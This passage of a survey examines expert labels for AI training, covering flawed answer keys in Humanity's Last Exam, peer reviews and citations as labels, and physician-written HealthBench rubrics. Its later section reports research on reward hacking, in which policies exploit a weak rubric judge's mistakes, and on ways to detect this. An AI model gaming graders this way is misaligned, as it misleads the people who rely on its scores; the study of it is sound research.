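Reviewers saw only questions that leading language models had failed to answer correctly. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 met this condition. Experts then reviewed those questions in two rounds. Scale AI announced 3,000 questions at the first public release, and the organisers later cut the exam to 2,500.

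The reviewers read each question together with its proposed answer and the reasoning behind it, and they did not have to verify that reasoning in full if doing so would take more than five minutes. GPQA's validators had to work out the answer themselves. Someone who is shown a plausible answer is less likely to notice that it is wrong, especially in five minutes.

### The FutureHouse audit

In July 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ríos (2025) recounts in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that FutureHouse used its own agent, Crow, together with independent specialists. Peer-reviewed research directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's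 *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the contradicted share at 29%, which would be about 93 questions.

FutureHouse blamed the selection procedure for favouring trick questions, such as which noble gas made up the smallest fraction of the Earth in a particular year.

A conflict with a published paper does not prove an answer key wrong, since papers also conflict with one another. Phan and colleagues responded by running their own checks and adding the results to their paper. Experts disagreed with the key on 15.4% of questions overall and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. When a single reviewer judged each question, the figure was 25%. So the result depends a good deal on how many people review each question and what they count as a fault. The organisers also introduced HLE-Rolling, an edition meant to be updated as people find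 errors.

The physics questions seem to have similar problems. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found 16 whose official answers were wrong or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. In one about metal fatigue, the answer depends on the maximum number of load cycles. The key assumes 10⁷, but 10⁶ is equally standard, so a model that uses 10⁶ is marked wrong for a reason unrelated to its physics.

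### Corrected editions

FutureHouse released its own corrected subset, HLE Bio/Chem Gold, with 149 of the 321 questions. It includes only questions whose answer and reasoning passed checks by both Crow and the specialists.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) reviewed the whole exam. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its reasoning, and several leading models attempted the question eight times. In-house experts then made the final decision. If a question seemed repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose between them or combined them.

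| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 668 | 27% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The 1,143 revisions cover more than wrong answer keys. Of the 19 kinds of defect that Zhai and colleagues list, ten concern the written reasoning and only four the answer. The models' scores better indicate how many faults mattered. Across eight models, accuracy was 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected edition, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong. If those questions account for the whole gain, they make up very roughly a quarter of the exam.

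That estimate may be a little high, because the models' own attempts were part of the evidence for the corrections and could have biased the new keys towards answers that models tend to give. But experts made the final decisions, and a quarter is not far from the other audits' results.

### Why hard questions have more wrong keys

A model can fail a question because the question is difficult or because its answer key is wrong. A filter that keeps only the questions a model fails therefore removes most questions with correct keys but keeps nearly all those with wrong ones.

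Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions (5%) have wrong answer keys. A model answers 80% of the other 950 correctly and never matches a wrong key. It is marked wrong on 190 questions with correct keys and all 50 with wrong keys, so wrong keys account for about 21% of its 240 failures.

With a better model, wrong answer keys would account for a larger share of the failures. A model that answered 95% of the sound questions correctly would fail only about 48 of them, and just over half of all its failures would be on questions with wrong keys.

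GPQA's rule has the opposite effect, because a wrong key has to get past two experts who haven't seen it. Suppose each expert answers 75% of sound questions correctly and matches a wrong key 10% of the time, and that the experts' mistakes are independent of each other and of the model's.

| Questions kept | Sound keys | Wrong keys | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Those the model fails | 190 | 50 | 21% |
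| Those on which both experts match the key | 534 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Those that meet both conditions | 107 | 0.5 | 0.5% |

Hard questions with reliable answer keys are possible, but they take a lot of work to produce because only about one question in nine passes both filters. Assuming that experts err independently also overstates how reliable the keys are, because experts can share a misconception and probably do worse on the questions the model gets wrong.

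By the same arithmetic, the reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam may have had many wrong answer keys to catch. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and no model matched them, these would have made up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that reached review, or 27%. The true number is unknown, and contributors may have submitted several versions of one question. Contributors who rewrote a question until the models failed could also have introduced an error without noticing, because an error can make the models fail too.

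*BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of this kind of selection. The benchmark began with 380 multiple-choice questions from bioengineering research groups, all of which had passed expert review. After testing models on them, the researchers mixed the 20 questions the models answered least accurately with the 20 they answered most accurately, and gave them to experts from other groups who did not know which were which. The experts wanted to revise or remove 16 of the 20 hardest questions but only 5 of the 20 easiest. The sample is small and the experts objected to more than wrong answer keys, but the difference is large.

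Developers can use the same effect to find errors with less work. In the example with 1,000 questions, rechecking the 240 failures would uncover all 50 wrong keys for about a quarter of the work of rechecking every question. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did this with 73 multiple-choice questions from existing statistics exams, reviewing every question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam. One listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. The other questions with near-zero accuracy were difficult, relied on an image or referred to another question, so failure justifies checking a key but not deleting it.

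### Wrong keys in training

GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam are tests, but companies now sell similar questions for training. Turing, a data vendor, advertises harder questions in the style of Humanity's Last Exam. It offers questions that models fail in all eight attempts for use in supervised fine-tuning, and questions that models occasionally get right for use in reinforcement learning. It says that several experts agree on each answer. The advertisement shows that developers can buy training data selected by difficulty, but not that training on it works.

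The effect of a wrong answer key depends on how it is used in training. In fine-tuning on written solutions, the model learns to imitate the faulty reasoning, and wrong keys should be most concentrated among questions that models never solve. Under GRPO, a question with a wrong numerical key usually has no effect, because the policy almost never produces that exact number and all eight answers fail. Multiple choice is riskier. If seven answers pick the correct option and one happens to pick the option wrongly marked correct, the wrong answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each correct one gets −0.38. The training software would assign the same advantages if the policy had solved a hard question once in eight attempts.

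These errors are systematic because the answer key stays the same every time the question comes up. But a wrong key for one chemistry question doesn't give the policy a trick that works on the next one, unlike the word "python" in the arithmetic experiments. The damage is therefore more likely to resemble that from faulty bug-fix tasks. This is an argument by analogy, and the size of the effect could well differ for science questions, where the policy writes a single answer instead of editing a project over many turns.

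### What a key cannot grade

An answer key also covers only the final answer, not the steps leading to it. Yeadon and colleagues had three leading models write 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 of the physics questions. Of the 154 solutions whose final answer matched the key, corrected where necessary, 24 contained a false step. A reward based on the key would reinforce all 154 equally.

Labelling the steps would catch these cases, but experts agree much less on steps than on final answers. In a pilot study, six annotators independently marked 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step went wrong first.

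Most scientific work has no short answer. There are several good ways to design an experiment, interpret a surprising result or decide which of two explanations to pursue. Phan and colleagues excluded open-ended questions from their exam to allow automatic grading, so even a flawless edition would not cover this work.

In 218 of *BioEVAL*'s tasks, a model reads a research paper without its abstract and has to write one. Ye and colleagues score the result by how close it is in meaning to a reference text, and the best score was 0.72. Similarity is a weak substitute for an answer key, because an abstract that reports an increase where the experiment found a decrease could still closely resemble the original. Catching that mistake takes a grader with criteria written for the task, or a specialist who reads the paper.

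## Peer reviews and expert comparisons of research as labels

Specialists already judge whole papers when they review them for journals and conferences. In machine learning, many of these reviews are public. ICLR, one of the field's large conferences, publishes its reviews and scores on the website OpenReview, so developers can turn them into training labels without hiring reviewers.

It is less clear what the labels mean, because an overall score combines several different judgments. *PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) lists three purposes of reviewing, taken from the criteria of a machine-learning journal: judging whether accurate and convincing evidence supports a paper's claims (soundness), whether the paper is interesting, and whether it is clear. Some developers add a fourth, predicting how influential the paper will be. A paper can do well on one of these and badly on another.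 For example, a careful replication can be sound and attract little interest, and an exciting paper can collect hundreds of citations despite a flawed experiment.

ICLR reviewers also give a separate score for soundness, which *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses to label 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from submissions. This makes the label more specific, but it still depends on which reviewers the paper got.

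### Two committees judging the same papers

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, has twice measured how much the choice of reviewers affects decisions. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, gave 166 submissions to two independent committees. The committees reached different decisions on 43 of them, or 26%. When the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 submissions, the committees disagreed on 23%.

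The two committees agreed on 77% of papers, but both rejected most papers, so they would often have agreed by chance. The organisers estimated that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its reviewing again. Together, the two figures imply that each committee accepted about 23% of the papers. Two committees accepting that share at random would agree on 0.23² + 0.77², or 65%, of papers. Compared with this baseline, the observed agreement gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.35.

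The second committee agreed with about 50% of the first committee's acceptances and 85% of its rejections. Cortes and Lawrence found a similar asymmetry when they later looked up citation counts for the 2014 submissions. Review scores correlated with citations among the rejected papers but not among the accepted ones. The two concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

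### Labelling each objection separately

A review usually contains several objections, and a reader can check many of them against the paper. Ryu and colleagues therefore label each objection, which they call a review point, instead of the whole review. They use two criteria, which they derived from the ratings and explanations of seven AI researchers:

- A point is **sound** if it relies on correct premises, according to the paper or knowledge in the field.
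- A point is **substantive** if it raises a moderate to significant concern that a main claim, or the central evidence for it, may not hold.

Suppose a paper claims that a new training method beats an old one on three datasets. The table shows how three objections would fare.

| Objection | Sound | Substantive |
|---|---|---|
| The method was tested on only one dataset | No, there were three | n/a |
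| One chart has the wrong unit on its axis, which is true | Yes | No |
| The old method got far less tuning, which the paper's appendix confirms | Yes | Yes |

The researchers collected the human reviews of 989 ICLR submissions from 2020 to 2023, then had GPT-5.2 write more. A language model split the human reviews into points, and the researchers removed those that did not concern soundness or that cited other work. This left 23,215 points, 62% of them written by people.

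GPT-5.4 then rated the soundness of each point as 0 (unsound), 1 (uncertain) or 2 (sound). It also rated, from 0 to 3, how directly the point challenged a main claim and how seriously it undermined that claim. A point counted as sound only if it scored 2 for soundness, and as substantive only if it scored at least 2 on both of the other scales.

| Label | Points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and substantive | 6,286 | 27.1% |
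| Sound but not substantive | 6,483 | 27.9% |
| Not sound | 10,446 | 45.0% |

GPT-5.4, not an expert, assigned these labels to objections written by human reviewers and GPT-5.2. The 45% is not an error rate for human reviewers, because it includes GPT-5.2's objections and objections that GPT-5.4 was unsure about.

To check the labels, three PhD students with more than three years of experience in AI research independently rated 226 points about seven of the papers. Their judgments of whether a point was both sound and substantive had an average correlation of 0.624 with GPT-5.4's and 0.597 with each other's. If each expert approves 27% of points, as GPT-5.4 did, a correlation of 0.597 means that a second expert would approve about 71% of the points the first one approved.

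GPT-5.4 agreed with these experts about as well as they agreed with one another, so it is a reasonable substitute for one of them, but no more reliable. Seven papers are a small sample from which to judge labels for 989.

### Rewarding precision and recall

Ryu and colleagues used the labels to train a model that writes reviews. Its reward combines precision, the share of its points that are sound and substantive, with recall, the share of the paper's known sound and substantive points that it finds:

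$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The papers have about six such known points each. The next table shows the reward for three possible reviews of a paper with six.

| Review | Good points | Known points found | Precision | Recall | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe objection | 1 of 1 | 1 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Six objections | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
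| Twenty objections | 5 of 20 | 5 of 6 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.38 |

One good point in the second review matches none of the known points, but it still raises precision. This matters because no list of a paper's faults is complete. When the researchers gave credit for precision only to points that matched the list, the trained model's F1 fell from 45.1 to 25.7.

The policy, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, was first trained to imitate the points that were sound and substantive, then trained with GRPO. The new points it wrote during GRPO had no labels from GPT-5.4, so a small model trained to imitate GPT-5.4's verdicts judged whether they were sound, and a larger model judged whether they were substantive and which known points they matched.

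The results below are averages over 100 test papers, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. The last three rows show what happened when the researchers removed one part of the reward.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 11.3 | 29.6 | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.0 | 55.2 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 73.8 | 39.1 |
| PaperCritic | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| PaperCritic, no reward for recall | 65.0 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
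| PaperCritic, no soundness check | 13.1 | 53.0 | 17.6 |
| PaperCritic, no substantiveness check | 52.8 | 35.2 | 36.1 |

Opus found far more of the known points than PaperCritic did, but fewer than a third of Opus's objections were sound and substantive. The last three rows also show how closely the policy's behavior depends on its reward. The policy missed nearly all the known points when it was trained without a reward for recall. Without a soundness check, only 13% of its points were good, presumably because it learned to raise serious-sounding objections based on false premises.

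GPT-5.4 supplied the labels, served as the teacher model for the soundness judge and graded the test, so PaperCritic may have learned to match GPT-5.4's particular judgments. When Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the same test, PaperCritic scored 44.4, DeepSeek 33.3 and Opus 33.1. PaperCritic's lead therefore does not depend on using GPT-5.4 as the grader, although the list of known points still came from GPT-5.4's labels.

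There is much less evidence from people. Seven researchers each compared PaperCritic's review of one paper with DeepSeek's, and five preferred PaperCritic's. If the two were equally good, PaperCritic would win at least five of seven comparisons 23% of the time.

Training on ICLR papers also improved other kinds of review, again as judged by GPT-5.4. On papers from *Nature* and related journals, F1 rose from 22.7 to 58.7. The gains were smaller for reviews of code (7.2 to 10.5) and legal contracts (13.8 to 20.1). A larger model did not help. An 8-billion-parameter version scored only 34.9 on the ICLR test, and the researchers suggest that a weaker starting model or too little tuning may be the cause.

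### Learning from whole reviews

Earlier projects mostly trained models to reproduce what human reviewers had written. Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, used reinforcement learning on about 17,900 conference papers. A separate model searches for related work, and the policy uses the results to write a review and a rating from 1 to 10. Part of its reward depends on how close the rating is to the average human one:

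$$R_{\text{rating}} = \exp\left(-\frac{(s - \hat{s})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the average human rating, $\hat{s}$ is the policy's rating, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the reward falls as the two ratings diverge. With a $\sigma$ of 1, a rating one point off earns a reward of 0.61 and a rating two points off earns 0.14.

This reward alone led to generic reviews with little analysis. The researchers therefore added a second part to the reward. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model compared the policy's review with a reference review, and the policy earned 1 if its review won. For some papers, the reference was another language model's summary of the human reviews.

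Many papers have average ratings between 5 and 6, so a policy can do fairly well by rating every paper about 6. In early attempts the policy did this, so the researchers fine-tuned it on example reviews first and gave more weight to papers with extreme ratings.

The rating label has the noise that NeurIPS measured, though averaging several reviewers' ratings reduces it. The comparison is an ordinary preference label from a language model, with a single verdict on the whole review that combines factual accuracy with completeness, clarity and other qualities. If the winning review contains a false objection, training reinforces that objection too.

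Ryu and colleagues trained one copy of their 4-billion-parameter model with a preference reward of this type, and others by imitation, by similarity to human reviews and with DPO. None scored above 23.7, while PaperCritic scored 45.1. The comparison favours PaperCritic because the test measures exactly what PaperCritic's reward measured. ReviewRL is also meant to cover things that PaperCritic leaves out by design, such as how a paper relates to earlier work.

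A reviewed paper's authors are another possible source of labels. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that use authors' replies to reviewers to identify valid and useful comments. An author who concedes a point usually has a good reason to, but authors may also concede to please a reviewer, or dispute a criticism because it threatens the paper. Ryu and colleagues consider such labels too noisy.

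### The more cited of two papers

Reviewers judge a paper before anyone has used it, whereas citations show what other researchers did with it afterwards and are available for millions of papers. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to build 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period. In each pair, one paper has significantly more citations and is labelled as better.

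The policy reads the titles and abstracts of both papers, reasons about them and predicts which paper has more citations. It receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise, and GRPO uses these rewards to train it. In tests, a prediction counts as correct only if the model picks the right paper in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%. The table gives accuracy before and after training for two sizes of Qwen3.

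| Test | Pairs | 4 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 1,000 | 58.1% → 77.3% | 69.7% → 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 64.7% → 80.9% | 71.7% → 83.1% |
| ICLR review scores | 611 | 65.3% → 79.4% | 76.8% → 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 70.5% → 82.6% | 78.1% → 86.3% |

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test without this training. The third row shows that both models became better at predicting review scores without training on them, so the features that attract citations must overlap with those that reviewers reward.

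Citations also reflect things other than quality. Matching papers by field and period removes some of these influences, but famous authors, well-known institutions and fashionable topics may still attract extra citations. Tong and colleagues tested this with 541 pairs in which both papers had links to the same university researcher, and 245 pairs on closely similar topics. Training still raised accuracy on these pairs by 8.3 to 11.8 points, compared with 13.0 and 19.2 points on the main test. Part of what the models learned may therefore concern authors and topics, although the sets of pairs also differ in other ways.

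Some important papers receive few citations for years, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge, and researchers also cite papers to criticise them or because they provide a useful tool. A title and abstract also reveal little about whether the experiments were sound. Comparing citation counts gives a verified label for which of two papers has more citations, but as a label for which paper is better, it reflects the combined preferences of everyone who chose what to cite.

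The researchers then used the 4-billion-parameter judge to train models that propose research ideas. For each of 4,000 recent papers, the model being trained suggests several follow-up ideas, and the judge compares every pair. Eight ideas, for example, would require 28 comparisons. Each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

A panel of three language models preferred the larger trained policy's ideas to the untrained model's 81.5% of the time. When the judge was a model that had never trained on citations, the figure was still 73.0%, so 23 of the 31.5 points above an even split did not require citation labels. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so the result shows only that other language models preferred them.

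Developers can also use citations to correct reviewers' verdicts. *ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a reviewing model to give high ratings to papers that later attracted many citations. Among 1,000 papers that one venue had rejected and another later published, it reports that the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.776 with citations, compared with 0.492 for human reviewers' ratings. The size of this improvement is doubtful because the human figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's own breakdown, in which reviewers gave the most cited tenth of these papers an average of 5.32 and the least cited tenth 5.06.

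### Experts choosing between proposals

Asking experts directly avoids the confounding in citation counts, but it is slow and experts often disagree. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers judged 135 research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in response to 45 questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

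The researchers' initial preferences between two proposals matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards, but discussion combined with confidence did, as the table shows.

| Preferences for proposals answering the same question | Comparisons | Agreement with other researchers |
|---|---|---|
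| All, before discussion | 370 | 53% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 76 | 59% |
| All, after discussion | 353 | 49% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 65 | 68% |
| Strong confidence and a gap of at least two points, after discussion | 19 | 83% |

The final benchmark also includes pairs of proposals that answer different questions. It has 92 pairs, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of the labels. The schedule allotted about 90 hours of expert time to scoring and discussion, or roughly one hour for each pair that passed the filters. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels. The researchers used the pairs only to test models, so the benchmark does not show how training on such labels would affect a model.

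Filtering leaves a cleaner but less representative set of comparisons. It removes the close calls, where a researcher choosing between two reasonable projects would most want advice.

Some of the disagreement came from mistakes that discussion can fix, such as misreading a proposal. In other cases the researchers disagreed about how well a technique would work. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, argue that such differences can reflect lasting personal taste, such as a preference for new concepts or for broad applicability. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each made 25 choices between proposals. The paper's system learned their preferences from 15 of each researcher's choices and was tested on the other ten.

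Two of the seven quantum researchers judged the same ten pairs and made opposite choices on five. The study's researchers selected this case as an illustration, so it does not show how often quantum researchers disagree in general. It also does not show that the disagreement is stable, since two people choosing at random would differ on about five pairs out of ten.

Learning each researcher's individual taste barely improved predictions of their choices in this experiment. A model of researchers' preferences in general scored 0.680 on the test choices, and the personalised version scored 0.693, on a measure that gives more weight to confident choices. With only 70 test choices, the difference is equivalent to about one choice. Strong and consistent personal tastes should have produced a larger improvement, but fifteen examples per person may be too few to learn from, so the result does not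 rule out such tastes.

### Expert judgments or expert preferences

There is a good case for treating these labels as more than preferences, because the experts know the field, have time to read and can give reasons that others can examine. The 77% agreement in *TASTE* also suggests that their confident judgments are partly reproducible. Different signals lead to similar judgments as well. When Fan and colleagues replaced their general model with Tong and colleagues' citation-trained judge, the personalised version still scored 0.644, although its general preferences came from citations rather than from quantum researchers' choices.

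A choice between two research proposals has the same form as a vote between two chatbot answers, and training would use it in the same way. Nobody has yet done the proposed research, so even the best-informed rater has no result to check. A model trained on such choices could learn to write proposals that impress experts, whether or not the projects would succeed. Averaging over more experts would reduce random error but also favour projects with broad appeal over those that a few specialists consider outstanding.

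The same review can provide both verified labels and judgments. Anyone can check whether a paper tested one dataset or three by reading it, so a label based on that check is verified, even if the person or model checking sometimes makes a mistake. How seriously a flaw weakens the main claim is more a matter of judgment. The three experts who checked PaperCritic's labels agreed less on severity (correlation 0.557) than on soundness (0.640).

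A stronger check on a proposal would be to carry out the project, and Tong and colleagues suggest doing this for some of their generated ideas. The outcome would show whether an idea worked, but experts would still have to judge whether the result was worth having.

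## Physician-written grading criteria

Experts cannot read every answer that a model writes during training. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026), GRPO sampled 16 answers to each of 12,519 medical prompts in each of five passes through the data, and an LLM judge graded all of the roughly one million answers. A physician can still guide training at this scale by writing one rubric per prompt that lists what a good answer should contain and avoid. The judge then applies that rubric to every answer to the prompt.

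### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, is the best-known collection of physician-written grading criteria. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, developed by 262 physicians from 60 countries. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that some conversations are synthetic and others come from people trying to make models fail. The user in a conversation may be a patient or a health professional.

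Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI search summaries, used 41,180 criteria from HealthBench. About 85% of these were specific to one conversation, and 30% described content that an answer should avoid.

Each criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes content to avoid. GPT-4.1 checks whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the total points for the criteria met, divided by the maximum possible. HTN's *openai introduces healthbench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health ai systems* (2025) quotes this scoring rule from OpenAI.

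Suppose a 58-year-old man says his chest has felt tight for 20 minutes and asks whether it is heartburn. A model replies: "It could be heartburn, but a heart attack can feel the same. Take an antacid, and call an ambulance if the tightness hasn't gone in half an hour." The table grades this reply against four invented criteria.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call emergency services now | +10 | No | 0 |
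| Explains that a heart attack can feel like heartburn | +5 | Yes | +5 |
| Uses words that a layperson understands | +2 | Yes | +2 |
| Advises the user to wait before seeking help | −6 | Yes | −6 |

The maximum is 10 + 5 + 2 = 17, so the score is 1/17, or 0.06. If the reply told him to call an ambulance immediately, it would score 17/17.

### Agreement between the judge and physicians

OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 as the judge by comparing its grades with 60,896 physician grades of 29,511 answers. Its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met", was 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the test on a sample of 3,000 and got 0.707. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a judge that marked every criterion as met would score only 0.44.

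Physicians also disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can do. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports a disagreement rate of 22.5% overall and 30.0% for criteria on whether the model should ask for more context. If two physicians each independently marked a random 77% of criteria as met, they would disagree 35% of the time.

These grades cover only the 34 consensus criteria. Criteria written for a single conversation may be easier to apply because many name a particular fact, but this test does not measure that.

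The criteria can also be wrong. *Position* (2026) used a language model and manual checks to compare the 985 clinical criteria in a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional, with medical guidelines. The guidelines supported 881 of the criteria and contradicted 28. Most of the rest concerned matters the guidelines did not mention.

### From criteria to a training reward

Gunjal and colleagues (ICLR 2026) used rubrics as rewards for GRPO. GPT-4o, rather than physicians, wrote the criteria in their main medical dataset. It worked from reference answers to about 20,000 questions and wrote an average of 7.5 criteria per question. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with dangerously acidic blood. An "essential" criterion requires the answer to recommend about 150 milliequivalents, and an "important" one requires it to explain why doctors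 correct only part of the imbalance at first.

The researchers compared two ways of turning the criteria into a reward. In explicit scoring, the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the weights of those it meets. In implicit scoring, the judge reads the whole list and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10. Implicit scoring did better overall, but the score does not show which criteria the judge thought the answer had met, so mistakes are harder to trace.

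The best rubric method raised results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA Diamond, compared with a judge that gave scores from 1 to 10 without criteria. These gains are relative, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 20 to about 26.

Gunjal and colleagues also trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, for which physicians' own criteria were available, and tested the policies on 1,000 others.

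| Reward during training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Overall score, no criteria | 23.9 |
| Overall score, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written criteria, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Model-written criteria, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Physician-written criteria | 34.8 |

Criteria that a model derived from reference answers worked about as well as physician-written criteria. The score fell by almost four points when the model had no reference answer, so experts are still needed. The results suggest that an expert can write a good answer and leave a model to turn it into criteria.

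### Physicians as editors

In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had physicians edit criteria that a model had drafted. They took 7,034 medical questions, each with two answers, from public preference datasets, and three physicians chose the better answer to each question. All three agreed on 55.2% of the pairs, which implies that two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average. The physicians agreed with the original users' votes less often, in 60 to 64% of cases.

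GPT-5.1 then drafted criteria that reflected the majority's choice. One physician suggested changes, a second checked the revised list, and the process repeated until both approved. Three quarters of the lists passed in the first round. The work took 632 hours, or 5.4 minutes per question. If that includes the three initial choices as well as the reviews, the physicians spent only about a minute on each step.

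The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on several versions of the criteria. HealthBench Hard consists of the benchmark's more difficult conversations, and the last column comes from a separate medical test.

| Criteria used in training | HealthBench Hard (%) | HealthBench (%) | Safety and ethics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
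| Drafts edited by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 |
| Criteria from general principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 |
| The same, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 |

The unedited drafts account for 16.0 points of the 17.7-point rise from 5.2% to 22.9%. Editing mattered more on the full benchmark, where it added 4.1 of the 10.4 points gained, but the safety score was lower with the edited criteria than with the drafts. The drafts also relied on physicians, because GPT-5.1 was told which answer they preferred. The experiment has no version based on the original users' votes, so it does not show how much the physicians' choices contributed.

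### Reusing general criteria

The "general principles" in the table are 119 rules that Lyu and colleagues distilled from the edited criteria with physicians' help. For example, an answer about a possible emergency should give ordered next steps in calm language. GPT-5.1 can turn the relevant principles into criteria for a new question without a physician writing anything. On the same 7,034 questions, these criteria did about as well as the edited ones.

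Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, reduced the list further by grouping similar HealthBench criteria about handling health data, such as those against inventing patient details and inventing laboratory results, and condensing the groups into 29 general criteria. For each prompt, a language model selects the relevant ones, 11.5 on average. A policy based on Qwen3-32B scored 0.416 on unseen health-data conversations with this selection and 0.279 when every criterion applied to every prompt.

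Policies trained on the 29 criteria with selection performed about as well as those trained on the criteria physicians originally wrote for each conversation. Physicians wrote an average of 10.5 criteria per conversation, so 1,000 new conversations would require about 10,500 new criteria, while the general list would need no additions. But the researchers trained each version only once. A general list can include a penalty for invented information, but not the facts that matter in one case, such as 150 milliequivalents of bicarbonate.

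### Criteria that the judge misapplies

In the chest-pain example, a judge might mark the first criterion as met because the reply contains the word "ambulance", even though the reply recommends waiting half an hour. This would raise the score from 1/17 to 11/17, or 0.65.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when a policy trains on such mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models regraded the answers. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria newly marked as met by the training judge were rejected by all three panel members. The table shows the medical results.

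| Measure | Weak judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 against medical experts | 0.763 | 0.802 |
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Newly met criteria that the panel rejected | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Best HealthBench score | 0.293 | 0.319 |
| HealthBench score at the end | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The two judges differed by only four points when measured against experts, but that comparison used a fixed set of answers from other models. As in the arithmetic experiments, such a test poorly predicts how reliable a judge will be in training, when the policy can learn to exploit its mistakes.

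The mistakes fell into three groups. In 36% of them, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer implied but did not state, and in 29% it accepted related content in place of what the criterion required. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but in almost the same proportions.

Training with the weak judge still produced gains. After step 200, the policy lost about a quarter of its improvement on HealthBench, as graded by GPT-4.1. Rezaei and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in training, but used GPT-5.4 for testing. They selected the checkpoint with the best score on a related test and found gains of 1.8 to 9.4 points on HealthBench across four models.

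Stopping training at the right time therefore helps, and developers can tell when to stop by regrading some answers with a stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that if the training judge had a constant bias, the gap between the two judges' scores would stay constant. A gap that widens during training suggests that the policy is exploiting the training judge.

Rezaei and colleagues also tried training without the judge. A frozen copy of the model receives the criteria with the prompt, and the policy learns to match the copy's probabilities for each token without being given the criteria. This raised scores on two medical tests by an average of 6.1 points, compared with 5.9 for GRPO with the weak judge. This method avoids the judge's mistakes but still depends on the criteria being complete.

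### Criteria that nobody wrote

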